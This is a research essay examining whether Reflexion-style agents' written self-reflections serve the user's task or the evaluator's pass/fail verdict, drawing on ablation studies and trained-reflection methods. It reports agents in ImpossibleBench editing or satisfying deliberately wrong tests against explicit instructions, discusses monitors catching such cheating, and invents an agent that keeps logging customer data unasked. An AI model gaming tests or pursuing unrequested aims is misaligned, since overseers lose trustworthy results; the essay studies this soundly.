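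The reflection on the shared profession of John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster served neither the task nor the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator rejected "novelist and screenwriter" and accepted "novelist". In the reflection, the model attributes the failure to its assumption that the two writers had the same profession, which the question presupposes. It then suggests that they may have several professions in common, which would favor the two-part answer the evaluator had just rejected. If the model wrote this before the second trial, the agent passed by giving a single profession despite the advice.

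Another reflection, if followed, would have led the agent to repeat its mistake. The question asks which role in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* is the best known of an actor who also starred in the film *Grown-Ups*. In the first trial, the agent finds the film's cast, which includes Sam Kelly, but then looks up Gorden Kaye, who is not in it, and gives Kaye's role. In its reflection, the agent recommends looking up Kaye again. In the second trial, it looks up Kelly and passes. Shinn and colleagues present the two trials as an example of an agent using self-reflection to find a better search method, but the method came from the question and the cast list.

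In the White Plains case, the reflection includes the accepted answer, the New York and New Jersey campaign. It also recommends giving the dates and locations of the battles to make the answer comprehensive. An answer that followed this advice would fail exact-match grading. The agent gave only the campaign's name and passed. A model trying to satisfy this evaluator would have recommended the shortest possible answer, but a person who had asked the question might well appreciate the dates. The model seems to have been writing for an imagined reader, probably because it did not know how the evaluator graded answers.

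The last pair concerns the field of a Nepalese politician's degree. The supplied text gives it as engineering, but the agent first lists all the fields in which universities usually award such a degree. In the reflection, the model correctly recognizes that it misread the question as one about a category of degrees. This lesson serves the task and the evaluator's verdict equally well.

These five reflections and the mug-and-desklamp one all discuss the task, and none of the six mentions an answer key or a grader. This is evidence against the suspicion that reflections are really about passing, but it is weak evidence, because the worked examples set the subject and the authors chose which runs to print. More fundamentally, the same lesson about the degree could have come from a model that wanted to answer the question or from one that wanted a pass. As with the mouse and the cheese, we can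 tell the two aims apart only in a case where they would lead to different behavior.

This matters for Shinn and colleagues' suggestion that people could improve safety by monitoring an agent's self-reflections to check its intent before it uses a tool. Someone who read only the Craig reflection would see an agent resolving to check its facts more carefully. To learn that the conclusion came from the verdict, they would have to compare the reflection with the trial before it.

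### Reward that changes weights and a verdict in words

The 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* gives a general reason to doubt that an agent that learns from reward must want reward. Reward strengthens the computations in a network that led to the rewarded action, but the network need not observe or represent the reward. What it ends up pursuing depends on which computations training strengthened. A robot rewarded for tidying a room might come to care about clear floors, or about putting objects in boxes, without caring about the reward. An agent could come to seek reward for its own sake, but showing that it does would require separate evidence.

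The essay thus challenges the idea that an agent's reward determines its goal, which Sutton and Barto treat as true by definition. If its argument applied directly to Reflexion, it would count against the view that the agent aims to pass the evaluator's check.

In Reflexion, the verdict doesn't change the model's weights. The model reads it as text, along with a request to avoid another failure. A model trained to follow instructions could adopt passing as an aim simply because the prompt includes that request. A network that never observes its reward cannot acquire the aim that way, so conclusions about such networks don't apply directly to Reflexion.

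The essay's caution still holds in a weaker form, since reading a verdict is different from pursuing a favorable one. A student can treat a poor mark as information about their work or as a number to raise, and may make the same revisions either way. We would need experiments to find out which way a model treats a failing verdict.

The same argument applies to the model's training. If developers rewarded the model during training for programming solutions that passed tests, it may enter the loop disposed to make tests pass, before it receives any verdict. An experiment on conflicts between task and evaluator should therefore distinguish what the model does on its first attempt from what it does after repeated failures.

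### When the tests contradict the instruction

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such conflicts deliberately. It takes programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has repairs to real software with many files, and changes the tests so that no honest solution can pass. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, so that a function that should return 4 for some input has to return 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that requires a different result for the same input.

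Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that the altered tests rejected both the original human repair and an empty one, and removed the tasks that failed this check. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests, though they were instructed not to edit them. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests after each submission. In the main experiments, they were also instructed to follow the specification if it disagreed with the tests. Any pass therefore meant the agent had satisfied the evaluator by violating the task, and Zhong and colleagues call the share of such passes the cheating rate.

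GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally passed more tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These figures are minimums for how often the agents pursued the verdict at the expense of the task, because an agent could try to satisfy the altered tests and fail. The models date from 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones. But the figures show that capable agents sometimes follow the evaluator when it contradicts an explicit instruction, and often don't.

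#### The effect of the instruction's wording

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instruction on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. In the loosest version, they asked the agent to implement the specification and pass all the tests. In a second, they left out the request to pass the tests. Both versions prohibited modifying the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the impossible tasks under each.

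The second version is more informative because nobody had asked the agent to pass the tests, whereas under the loosest version passing them was part of the task. Both models usually passed anyway, so they apparently treated the tests and the failure messages as part of what the user wanted.

The strictest version told the agent to evaluate the tests critically, to stop and explain if any conflicted with the specification, and not to shape its code to pass them. With this wording, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The wording did not change performance on the original, solvable tasks by a statistically significant amount.

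The prompt's wording mattered less on SWE-bench. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 54% with strict guidance to 66% with a looser prompt, and Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 50% to 55%. Zhong and colleagues don't isolate the reason. An agent working across many files may find it harder to tell whether a test is wrong, or the instruction may have less influence in a longer task.

For GPT-5 on the simpler tasks, the instruction largely determined how much the evaluator influenced the agent. With the same tests and model, the rate fell from more than 85% under the loose wording, which left the evaluator's authority unchallenged, to 1% under wording that challenged it. The usual Reflexion prompt is closer to the loose wording, since it presents the failure as a fact and asks for a plan to avoid another. A designer who wanted lessons that served the task could instead ask the model to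 check the verdict before explaining it.

#### Repeated failures and the option to stop

Another comparison is closer to the Reflexion loop. Averaged over all the models, agents passed 33% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with one submission and 38% with several. The extra attempts also raised the pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may become more inclined to cheat after they fail to pass legitimately.

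Pressure from the verdict accounts for the five-point increase, but most of the behaviour appeared without it. The agents could read the tests before submitting anything, so they could try to pass them without failing first. This fits the idea that the tendency to satisfy tests comes largely from the model's training and its reading of the task, and that repeated verdicts add to it.

The researchers then let agents stop and flag a task for a human when they found an error in it. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Passing does not look like a fixed aim for the two OpenAI models, at least, because an agent determined to pass would have ignored the option, and these agents usually took it or otherwise declined to satisfy the tests. The ordinary Reflexion loop does not let an agent stop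 and flag a task in this way.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but it also reduced performance on solvable tasks. An agent has difficulty serving a criterion it can't see, so a Reflexion agent has far more opportunity to work towards its visible unit tests than towards a hidden answer key.

*ImpossibleBench* is close to an evaluator swap, and it avoids the problem of an agent that can't tell what has changed, because its agents could see the new criterion in the failed tests. But they had no history with the original tests and no stored reflections from earlier trials, so the experiment cannot show whether written lessons would make agents more or less likely to favor the evaluator's verdict over the task as stated.

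*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) argued that in-context reinforcement learning can make honest models exploit flaws in their reward. In this kind of learning, which Reflexion also uses, a model learns from feedback in its prompt with no change to its weights. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents sharing notes during a security test seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

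Reading an agent's text can reveal some of these cases. Zhong and colleagues had language models monitor full transcripts of what the agents did, and these monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. A stored reflection is a few sentences in which the agent describes itself, so a monitor given only the reflections would have less evidence.

### Training the model that writes the lessons

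Nothing in the original Reflexion loop favours writing lessons that lead to a pass. Later researchers have trained the self-reflection model with reward, so the reward influences which lessons it writes.

An early example, *Retroformer* (2023), keeps the actor frozen and fine-tunes a separate model that writes the reflections. Training can therefore improve the actor's performance only by changing the reflections it receives.

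Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, used one model both to attempt tasks and to reflect on its failures. If a checker rejects an answer, the model writes a reflection and tries again. If the second attempt passes, the training algorithm rewards only the words of the reflection, not those of the answer, because the researchers wanted the model to become better at reflecting in general rather than at one task. Their reflection prompts state the failure as firmly as Reflexion's do and ask the model to explain what went wrong so that it can do better next time.

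The experiments covered two tasks. In function calling, the model chooses a software tool and fills in its parameters, and its output must match a stored answer exactly. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target, and any valid equation passes. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models before and after training.

| Task | Model | Untrained, first attempt | Untrained, second attempt | Trained, first attempt | Trained, second attempt |
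|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Qwen-2-1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Function calling | Qwen-2-7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Countdown | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Countdown | Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

The models also improved on their first attempts, before they had written any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflections improved their reasoning in general. The same weights write the reflection and attempt the task, so rewarding the reflection also changed the actor.

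The smallest model's function-calling errors give some indication of what it learned. It chose the wrong tool in 21.3% of cases, down from 33.9%, while formatting errors fell from 8.2% to 4.8% and parameter errors stayed at 25.3%. Most of the 16-point gain on the first attempt therefore came from picking the right tool, which anyone setting the task would want. Only 3.4 points came from producing the required format, and even that is partly a real improvement, because a malformed call may not run.

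So this training seems to have served the task, in a setting where the checker was mostly right. But the reward depends only on the checker. If a stored answer were wrong, the algorithm would reward a reflection that led the model to that answer and give no reward to one that led it to keep the right answer. A reflection that contained the full solution would also earn the same reward as one that stated a general lesson. Bensal and colleagues do report that the trained models' reflections were shorter, clearer and more general than before, though they illustrate this with a single example.

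*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* applies directly here, because reward now changes the model's weights. The trained model doesn't necessarily have passing as a goal. But whatever its goals, training makes lessons more common if they tend to precede passes, so where the task and the verdict conflict, training favours the verdict.

The link between lesson and verdict takes another form in *RetroAgent*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, trained an agent that reflects after every attempt. Each reflection contains a lesson, an estimate of progress and a prediction, $c$, of whether the attempt succeeded. In one variant, the model receives the actual outcome $I^{\text{ext}}$ before it reflects. In the other, it sees only the trajectory, and its reflection earns

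$$R^{\text{reflect}} = R^{\text{ext}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{c = I^{\text{ext}}\},$$

where $R^{\text{ext}}$ is the task reward and the last factor is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 otherwise.

This reward is for anticipating the current verdict and does not depend on whether the lesson helps on a later attempt. The training objective still applies it to every word of the reflection, so a useless lesson next to an accurate prediction gets the same reward as a useful one. Because of the multiplication, if failed attempts have a task reward of zero, the model is rewarded only for correctly predicting successes.

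Zhang and colleagues' variant with trained reflection solved 95.6% of ALFWorld tasks, against 91.7% for the untrained variant, and 82.3% of WebShop tasks, against 78.9%. The two variants also differed in what the model saw when it reflected, so the gains don't measure the effect of the reward alone. They do show that a model can write useful reflections without being told the verdict. It has to learn to judge the attempt itself, but it still learns the evaluator's standard.

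The evaluator influences which lessons the actor receives, even though it does not reward the model for writing useful ones. Each stored lesson has a utility score, $u$, which starts at 0.5. Whenever the program retrieves the lesson, it updates the score to $(1-\beta)u + \beta\hat{u}$, where $\hat{u}$ is the success of the resulting attempt and $\beta$ sets the speed of the update. The program ranks lessons by this score, their relevance to the new task, and a bonus for those it has rarely used. Among equally relevant and equally tried lessons, the actor therefore tends to receive those that preceded passes.

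*R$^3$L* (2026) uses verified corrections as additional training examples, so a successful retry helps teach the model how to reflect. It reports that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, 73.9% of retries on ALFWorld earned a higher reward than the original attempt, but only 36.5% did on WebShop. The evaluator's verdict can be used to select good lessons only if the model produces some, and the model produces fewer of them on a task like WebShop.

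*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) separates what the reflection writer is asked to do from what earns it reward. The writer reads the results of one batch of tasks and produces a new system prompt, the standing instructions that the actor will receive. Its own instructions are to write for future tasks. To score the new prompt, however, the researchers have the actor repeat the previous batch with it. With $k$ tasks in the batch, the reward is

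$$\mathcal{R}(sp_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R(\text{LLM}_{act}, e_j^{(i-1)}, sp_i),$$

where $sp_i$ is the new prompt and $e_j^{(i-1)}$ is task $j$ from the previous batch.

The researchers scored the prompt on the previous batch of tasks to encourage the writer to fix the problems it had observed. A prompt full of general advice could score well, but so could one containing the answers to the old tasks, which would be useless for new ones. The reward alone does not distinguish between them, and the instruction to write for the future is meant to encourage general advice.

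## How much of the improvement comes from the verdict, and how much from the written lesson?

Researchers can remove either the verdicts or the reflections from a Reflexion loop and see whether the agent still improves. If it improved with verdicts alone but not with reflections alone, the evaluator would be directing the improvement, and the reflections would at most speed it up. If reflections alone were enough, the model would already have its own idea of success. Removing a part is a weaker test than replacing it with one that favors a different goal, but researchers have run the removal test many times.

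### Fifty programming problems in Rust

Shinn and colleagues removed the verdict and the written lesson one at a time on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. The model was GPT-4, which wrote its own tests.

| | No reflections | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

When the agent wrote reflections but had no tests, its code got worse. It could not tell when its code was right, so it never stopped early, and Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to harmful edits. Giving the agent tests but no reflections left its results unchanged. It still had the failed tests and the Rust compiler's detailed error messages, but its repairs did not take them into account.

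Tests without reflections did not raise the score, as they should have if the evaluator accounted for all of the improvement. Reflections without tests lowered it, which should not have happened if reflections reliably guided the model by themselves. It seems more plausible that the tests identify which code needs changing and the reflections help the model find the change.

The numbers are small. Each 8-point difference is four problems, and even if no problem moved the other way, a fair coin would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The 16-point gap between reflecting with tests and reflecting without them is harder to put down to luck. (The appendix's outline of the prompt without reflections still lists a reflection among its parts, which is probably a copying error.)

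StarChat-beta, the weaker model, gained nothing from Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only stronger models can specify their own corrections, but StarChat-beta's tests may have been as poor as its reflections, so this result does little to separate the effect of the verdict from that of the written lesson.

In the Reflexion paper's HotPotQA experiment, the same answer key judged two agents. Both received the relevant Wikipedia text and their own last attempt, and one also received a written reflection on that attempt. The reflection added 8 percentage points to accuracy. This is a fair measure of what a lesson adds to a verdict, though on only 100 questions. No agent in the comparison had a lesson without a verdict.

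### What a bare "wrong" gives away

A verdict contains more information when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers, one of them right, and an agent tries them in random order without repeating any. The right answer is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the agent finds it by trial $m$ with probability

$$P(m) = \frac{m}{k}.$$

With two options, success by the second trial is certain, so an agent could switch from Doherty to Craig without learning anything about either musician. With five options, the agent succeeds within three trials 60% of the time. With a thousand, that falls to 0.3%, so a bare verdict is nearly useless.

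A model usually does better than chance on its first answer. If that answer is right with probability $a$ and the later guesses are random, the formula becomes

$$P(m) = a + (1-a)\,\frac{m-1}{k-1}.$$

To eliminate answers this way, an agent only needs to remember which ones were rejected. An agent that forgot its first guess and guessed at random each time would have a 75% chance of solving a two-option question by the second trial, while one that gave the same answer every time would never recover from a mistake.

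Something like this probably happened to Shinn and colleagues' baseline agents on HotPotQA, which retried without reflections and solved none of the questions they had failed at first. Their temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, was 0.7. *ContraPrompt* (2026), a method for improving prompts by comparing failed and successful attempts, uses a temperature of 1.0 because retries at lower settings tend to repeat the same failed reasoning with minor changes. A plain retry is therefore a weak baseline for Reflexion unless the agent varies its answers or knows which ones have failed.

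### When the correct answer decides when to stop

The best-known criticism of Reflexion's question-answering results is that much of the improvement came from using the answer key. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. One version stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, as Reflexion does, and the other always ran both rounds. The benchmarks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and the 100 HotPotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used, this time without access to Wikipedia.

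| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Stopping when correct | No stopping signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose when the loop used the answer key and fell when it didn't. With the key, no score could have fallen, because the loop did not revise correct answers. The models wrote reviews in both versions, so the reviews cannot explain the difference.

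Huang and colleagues then replaced the model's corrections with random guesses among the remaining options. After two rounds on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, accuracy was 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 91.0% for GPT-4. The second formula above gives the same figures for $k=5$ and $m=3$. Random guessing nearly matched GPT-3.5's own corrections and beat GPT-4's by more than five points.

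On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of its errors with the answer key. Elimination cannot explain this gain, because the answer can be any number. But the experiment did not include plain retries, which might have done as well.

Huang and colleagues raised the dependence on the answer key as a criticism of benchmark scores, and they accept that the setting is realistic where a program can check the work, as unit tests do for code. The dependence is also evidence about what sets the objective, because the same models, writing the same kind of reviews, improved when an outside standard determined when they stopped and got worse when it didn't.

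#### Reflection with no verdict

Part of the damage in the version without a key came from the request to find problems. In *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) compared prompt wordings on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with Llama-3 8B, a small open model. When the prompt asked for mistakes, the model abandoned 17% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 59.9%. When the prompt asked it to verify that the answer was correct, it abandoned only 0.3% of its correct answers and its accuracy was 65.0%, but 96% of its wrong answers stayed wrong. Better wording prevented the harm but did little to help the model distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

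Reflexion's prompts are also written as if the agent had made a mistake, so when the agent's own tests reject good code, the prompts could cause the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues measured.

Even asking a model again can act as a verdict, because it suggests that the last answer was wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, removed that hint too. They had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers, criticise each one, and then produce a final answer from all of them. On HotPotQA, exact-match accuracy fell from 50.5% to 37.0%. When people judged the answers by meaning, accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 76.2%, so much of the exact-match drop probably came from differences in wording.

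On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers, reflection raised one automatic score from 66.8 to 72.8, while combining four answers without criticisms lowered it to 60.7. Written lessons can therefore improve answers even without a verdict. Li and colleagues conclude from a closer analysis of HotPotQA that reflection helps mainly when the model's first answers are unreliable, and that it keeps helping for longer on harder questions. When a model is usually right, reflection has more correct answers to change into wrong ones.

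### A reliable checker and no lesson

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, further separated the effect of the verdict from that of the written lesson, using four kinds of puzzle whose solutions a program can check perfectly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its vocabulary disguised.

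GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each. In some versions it checked its own answers, and in others they were checked by a sound verifier, a program that accepts every correct solution and no incorrect one. The verifier either reported only that the last answer was wrong or also named the first error, such as an expression that came to 12. In these versions, the prompt included all earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In the last version, GPT-4 received the original prompt 15 times, without history or feedback, and the verifier picked out a correct answer if there was one.

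| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier reports only "wrong" | Verifier names first error | Same prompt 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on every puzzle except Blocksworld. GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct graph colourings, so it kept replacing good answers until time ran out. Its criticisms also referred to connections that did not exist. With a sound verifier, scores rose on every puzzle, and telling the model what was wrong made little difference except on Blocksworld. Choosing the most common of 15 answers, with no verifier, left scores almost unchanged (6%, 14%, 42% and 4%), so the extra attempts were of little use without a reliable way to choose among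 them.

Stechly and colleagues use this result to challenge Reflexion's claim that reflections act as a "semantic" gradient signal. They argue that most of the improvement on their puzzles came from the soundness of the verifier. Similarly, Potamitis (2025) reports in *Are Retrials All You Need?* that letting a model retry whenever its answer is wrong, with no written feedback, often does better than more sophisticated reasoning methods.

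In these results, the loop improved with a verdict and no lesson, which meets half of the condition for saying that the evaluator supplies the direction. But repeating the same prompt doesn't steer the model. Its fifteenth attempt at a puzzle is no more likely to succeed than its first, and the verifier only detects a success when one occurs.

Suppose the Game of 24 verifier were replaced with one that accepted only expressions equal to 25, while the prompt still specified 24. The loop would return only expressions equal to 25, and few of them, because GPT-4 would still be generating attempts at 24. The evaluator would control what the loop returned, while the task instruction controlled what the model attempted. A rise in the pass rate therefore doesn't show that the evaluator sets the objective. To show that, any evaluator swap would have to move the attempts themselves towards the new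 criterion.

### What a lesson carries that a verdict cannot

The Blocksworld row is the best evidence in that table for the value of feedback in words. Fifteen independent attempts solved 68 problems and 25 attempts solved 72, whereas 15 would have solved nearly all of them if every problem had the same 40% chance of success on each attempt. More than a quarter of the problems were therefore very unlikely to be solved by repetition alone. When the verifier named the first mistaken step in a plan, GPT-4 solved 87, so this feedback let it solve some of those problems. However, the feedback came from a program that was always right, and a reflection the agent writes itself may be wrong.

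Reflexion's household experiment has the same structure. Both agents got the simulator's verdict and a fresh start after each failure, but the agent without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the agent with them kept solving new tasks through the twelfth. Shinn and colleagues explain that a reflection can identify an early mistake in a long attempt, or help the agent search a room with many drawers and shelves over several trials. A verdict of "fail" doesn't record which drawers were empty. But the agent without reflections had no such record from any other source either, so a plain list of places already searched might have closed some of the gap.

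*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared reflection with extra attempts more directly, while collecting successful attempts to use as training data. On HotPotQA, an agent built on the open model Llama-2-13B solved 37.1% of the training questions with three attempts at each. A second model then saw each failed attempt with its verdict and the retrieved text, and wrote a corrected version. This raised the share to 43.7%, or 50.8% after the second model was trained to write corrections. Up to six plain attempts per question solved fewer questions, so correction found answers more efficiently than repetition.

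Dou and colleagues also tested the corrections without a verdict, choosing the final answer by a vote among the attempts. Six plain attempts scored 30.8%, and three attempts with three corrections scored 32.0%, a difference of six questions in 500. When the correct answers were available as feedback, three attempts with three corrections scored 36.8%. The verdict therefore raised the score more than the corrections did here, though six plain attempts with access to the same answers might also have scored well.

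*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tests how much a reflection has to contain. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects including medicine and law, then retried those they had got wrong. Some versions of each agent were told only that the answer was wrong. Others also received keywords describing the error, general advice, an explanation, ordered instructions or a worked solution. The verdict alone significantly improved every model's score, and explanations, instructions and solutions helped more than keywords or advice.

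The detailed reflections had an advantage because the model saw the correct answer while writing them. A program then blacked out the answer, but Renze and Guven acknowledge that an explanation or a worked solution can still hint at it. A Reflexion agent's self-reflection model writes without seeing the correct answer. The scores also could not fall, since the agents retried only wrong answers. On a question with four options, choosing at random among the other three would correct a third of the errors. Renze and Guven suggest that the bare verdict may have helped by leading the model to its second most likely answer, a form of elimination, or by making it more careful.

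All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. *VRL-Bench* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer ones, including GPT-5.4 nano, on 640 computer-control tasks and 100 WebShop goals. It gives each agent six trials and compares plain retrying with Reflexion and two other methods that keep written notes. None of these three methods beat plain retrying in every setting. Reflexion had a higher success rate than plain retrying in four of the six combinations of model and environment, but some of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

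On WebShop, Reflexion reduced GPT-5.4 nano's average number of trials from 4.81 to 4.19. Shinn and colleagues had stopped testing on WebShop after four trials without progress, so a newer model may be able to write useful lessons where GPT-3 could not. But in *VRL-Bench* the direction of the effect varied by model, and a written lesson still doesn't reliably improve on trying again without one.

When lessons help in these experiments, they help the agent do the original task. The experiments scored the agent only on that task, so they could not have detected a lesson that gave the agent a different aim.

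## Can a stored lesson change the goal while the evaluator is running?

A stored lesson might send the agent after a goal other than its original task. That goal may persist while the evaluator is running if the agent can pursue it without failing. If pursuing it makes the agent keep failing, new lessons should replace the one that misled it, though the goal can last longer than this reasoning suggests.

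### Failure as a correction

Suppose a reflection contains an instruction to put the mug in a drawer, although the household agent's task is to examine it with the desklamp. In the next trial the agent puts the mug away, the simulator does not register success, and the self-reflection model writes a new reflection on the failure. The actor's prompt includes only the last three reflections, so the misleading one drops out after three more failures. The task instruction appears unchanged in every trial. If the agent examines the mug with the desklamp in a later trial, it passes and the loop stops.

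Reflexion's memory discards lessons by age, not by results, so a correct lesson leaves the prompt as quickly as a wrong one. The evaluator's verdict can therefore correct an aim only through what the self-reflection model writes next. *RetroAgent*, by contrast, ranks lessons partly by their results.

That model may well write the same thing again. In the algorithm that Shinn and colleagues published, it reads the stored reflections before it adds one, so it can copy the mistaken aim into the new reflection, and the aim then remains in memory after the original is lost. The question-answering notebook withholds the earlier reflections, but the model can still repeat the aim because it reads the trajectory, in which the actor may have written that it is looking for a drawer.

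### How long a copied aim lasts

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on copying. It is an illustration, not a result from any of the papers. Let each new reflection restate the mistaken aim with probability $c$, independently of the others, and let $q = 1 - c$ be the probability that it omits the aim. Every trial fails, and the aim disappears after three omissions in a row. If $E_k$ is the expected number of further failed trials after $k$ consecutive omissions, then

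$$E_k = 1 + qE_{k+1} + cE_0, \qquad E_3 = 0,$$

which gives

$$E_0 = \frac{1 + q + q^2}{q^3}.$$

The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to an aim that enters the memory after the first trial.

| Chance of copying, $c$ | Expected life in failed trials | Chance that the aim is still in memory at trial 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1,110 | 99% |

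The ALFWorld experiment ran for 12 trials, so an aim that the model copied half the time would have an even chance of still being in memory at the end. On HotPotQA, the agent stopped after three consecutive failures on a question, and its memory had room for three reflections. The run therefore ended before the memory had to drop anything, and a mistaken aim from the first failure would have stayed in the prompt throughout, even if the model never repeated it. Programming agents kept only one reflection, so a single omission removes the aim, and it lasts $1/q$ failed trials on average, which is ten for $c = 0.9$.

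Real reflections are unlikely to be independent. Several copies of an aim in memory give the model more to imitate, which would make the aim last longer, while a series of failures might make the model less likely to repeat it. The near-identical reflections in the runs that Dixit and colleagues reran show that copying can be almost complete. But the researchers chose those runs because their reflections were repetitive, so the runs don't indicate a typical value of $c$.

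An aim can also stay in the prompt without controlling the agent. In the second desklamp trial, the actor didn't search in the order its reflection recommended. If an aim does make every trial fail, a user who accepts only passing work never receives the results. But a programming agent submits its last solution even if that solution failed the agent's own tests, so the user could receive work based on a mistaken aim.

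### Aims that cost the agent nothing

A more serious gap in the argument is that many different behaviours pass the same evaluator, so a stored lesson can move the agent from one to another without causing a failure.

In an invented programming task, the agent must write a function that removes duplicates from a list of customer records. The first version crashes on an empty list, so one of the agent's own tests fails. In the reflection, the model recommends handling empty lists and also saving every input to a log file, to make future failures easier to trace. The next version does both. The tests compare only the returned lists, so the code passes, the loop stops, and the agent submits a function that copies customers' details to disk. Nobody asked for the log, and the evaluator gave the model no reason to remove it.

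A lesson could replace part of the task in the same way. If the instruction also required the code to run quickly on very long lists, a reflection might still include advice to write the simplest possible code. That code could be slow on long lists and would still pass as long as the tests used only short ones.

Evaluators differ in how much room they leave for such aims. Exact-match grading leaves almost none in the answer, but it doesn't limit which pages the agent reads along the way. ALFWorld's simulator doesn't check whether the agent has left drawers open, although a long detour could use up the 30 actions the agent is allowed. A suite of six unit tests leaves much more room, because a function can do many things besides return the tested values.

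The evaluator therefore limits which goals an agent can pursue successfully, but the instruction, the model's dispositions and the stored lessons determine which of those goals the agent pursues.

### Means, intermediate goals and final goals

Most lessons that change an agent's plans don't change its goal. A lesson can suggest a new means, such as a different search term. It can set a new intermediate goal, a state the agent tries to reach because it leads to the outcome it wants. Or it can set a new final goal, which the agent would pursue even if it didn't help with the original task. An intermediate goal can be distinguished from a final one only when it stops being useful, as in the test that cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese.

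The six reflections that Shinn and colleagues print for household tasks and question answering are mostly about means.

| Task | What the reflection recommends | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mug and desklamp | Find the lamp on desk 1 before looking for the mug | Intermediate goal |
| *'Allo 'Allo!* role | Look up Gorden Kaye | Means |
| Writers' shared profession | Research both writers' backgrounds | Means |
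| Musician in more bands | Research past and current bands | Means |
| Battles near White Plains | Name the campaign, and add dates and locations | Corrected reading of the question, plus a new requirement |
| Politician's degree | Give a specific field, not a category of degrees | Corrected reading of the question |

The requirement for dates and locations comes closest to a new final goal, since neither the question nor the answer key requires them. But the model describes them as part of a complete answer, so it probably added the requirement as a way to do the task better.

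The lesson about the politician's degree is different because it concerns what the agent was looking for, and the agent's aim moved closer to the task between the two trials. But the reflection describes the second trial in the past tense, so the model apparently wrote it after the agent had passed, and the lesson can't have caused the change. Either the failing verdict or the record of the first attempt, which was also in the prompt, could have caused it.

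None of the six examples sets a final goal unrelated to the task, though a few selected examples can't show how rare such goals are. Such a goal might arise when an agent keeps pursuing a means after it has served its purpose. The log file in the invented programming task began as a way to trace failures and stayed in the code after the failures stopped. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use the term "intrinsification" for the general case, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective. An evaluator corrects this only if the leftover goal interferes with the task. An agent that kept going to desk 1 after someone had moved the lamp would start to fail, but it could keep writing a harmless-looking log without failing.

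### When reflection rewrites the instruction

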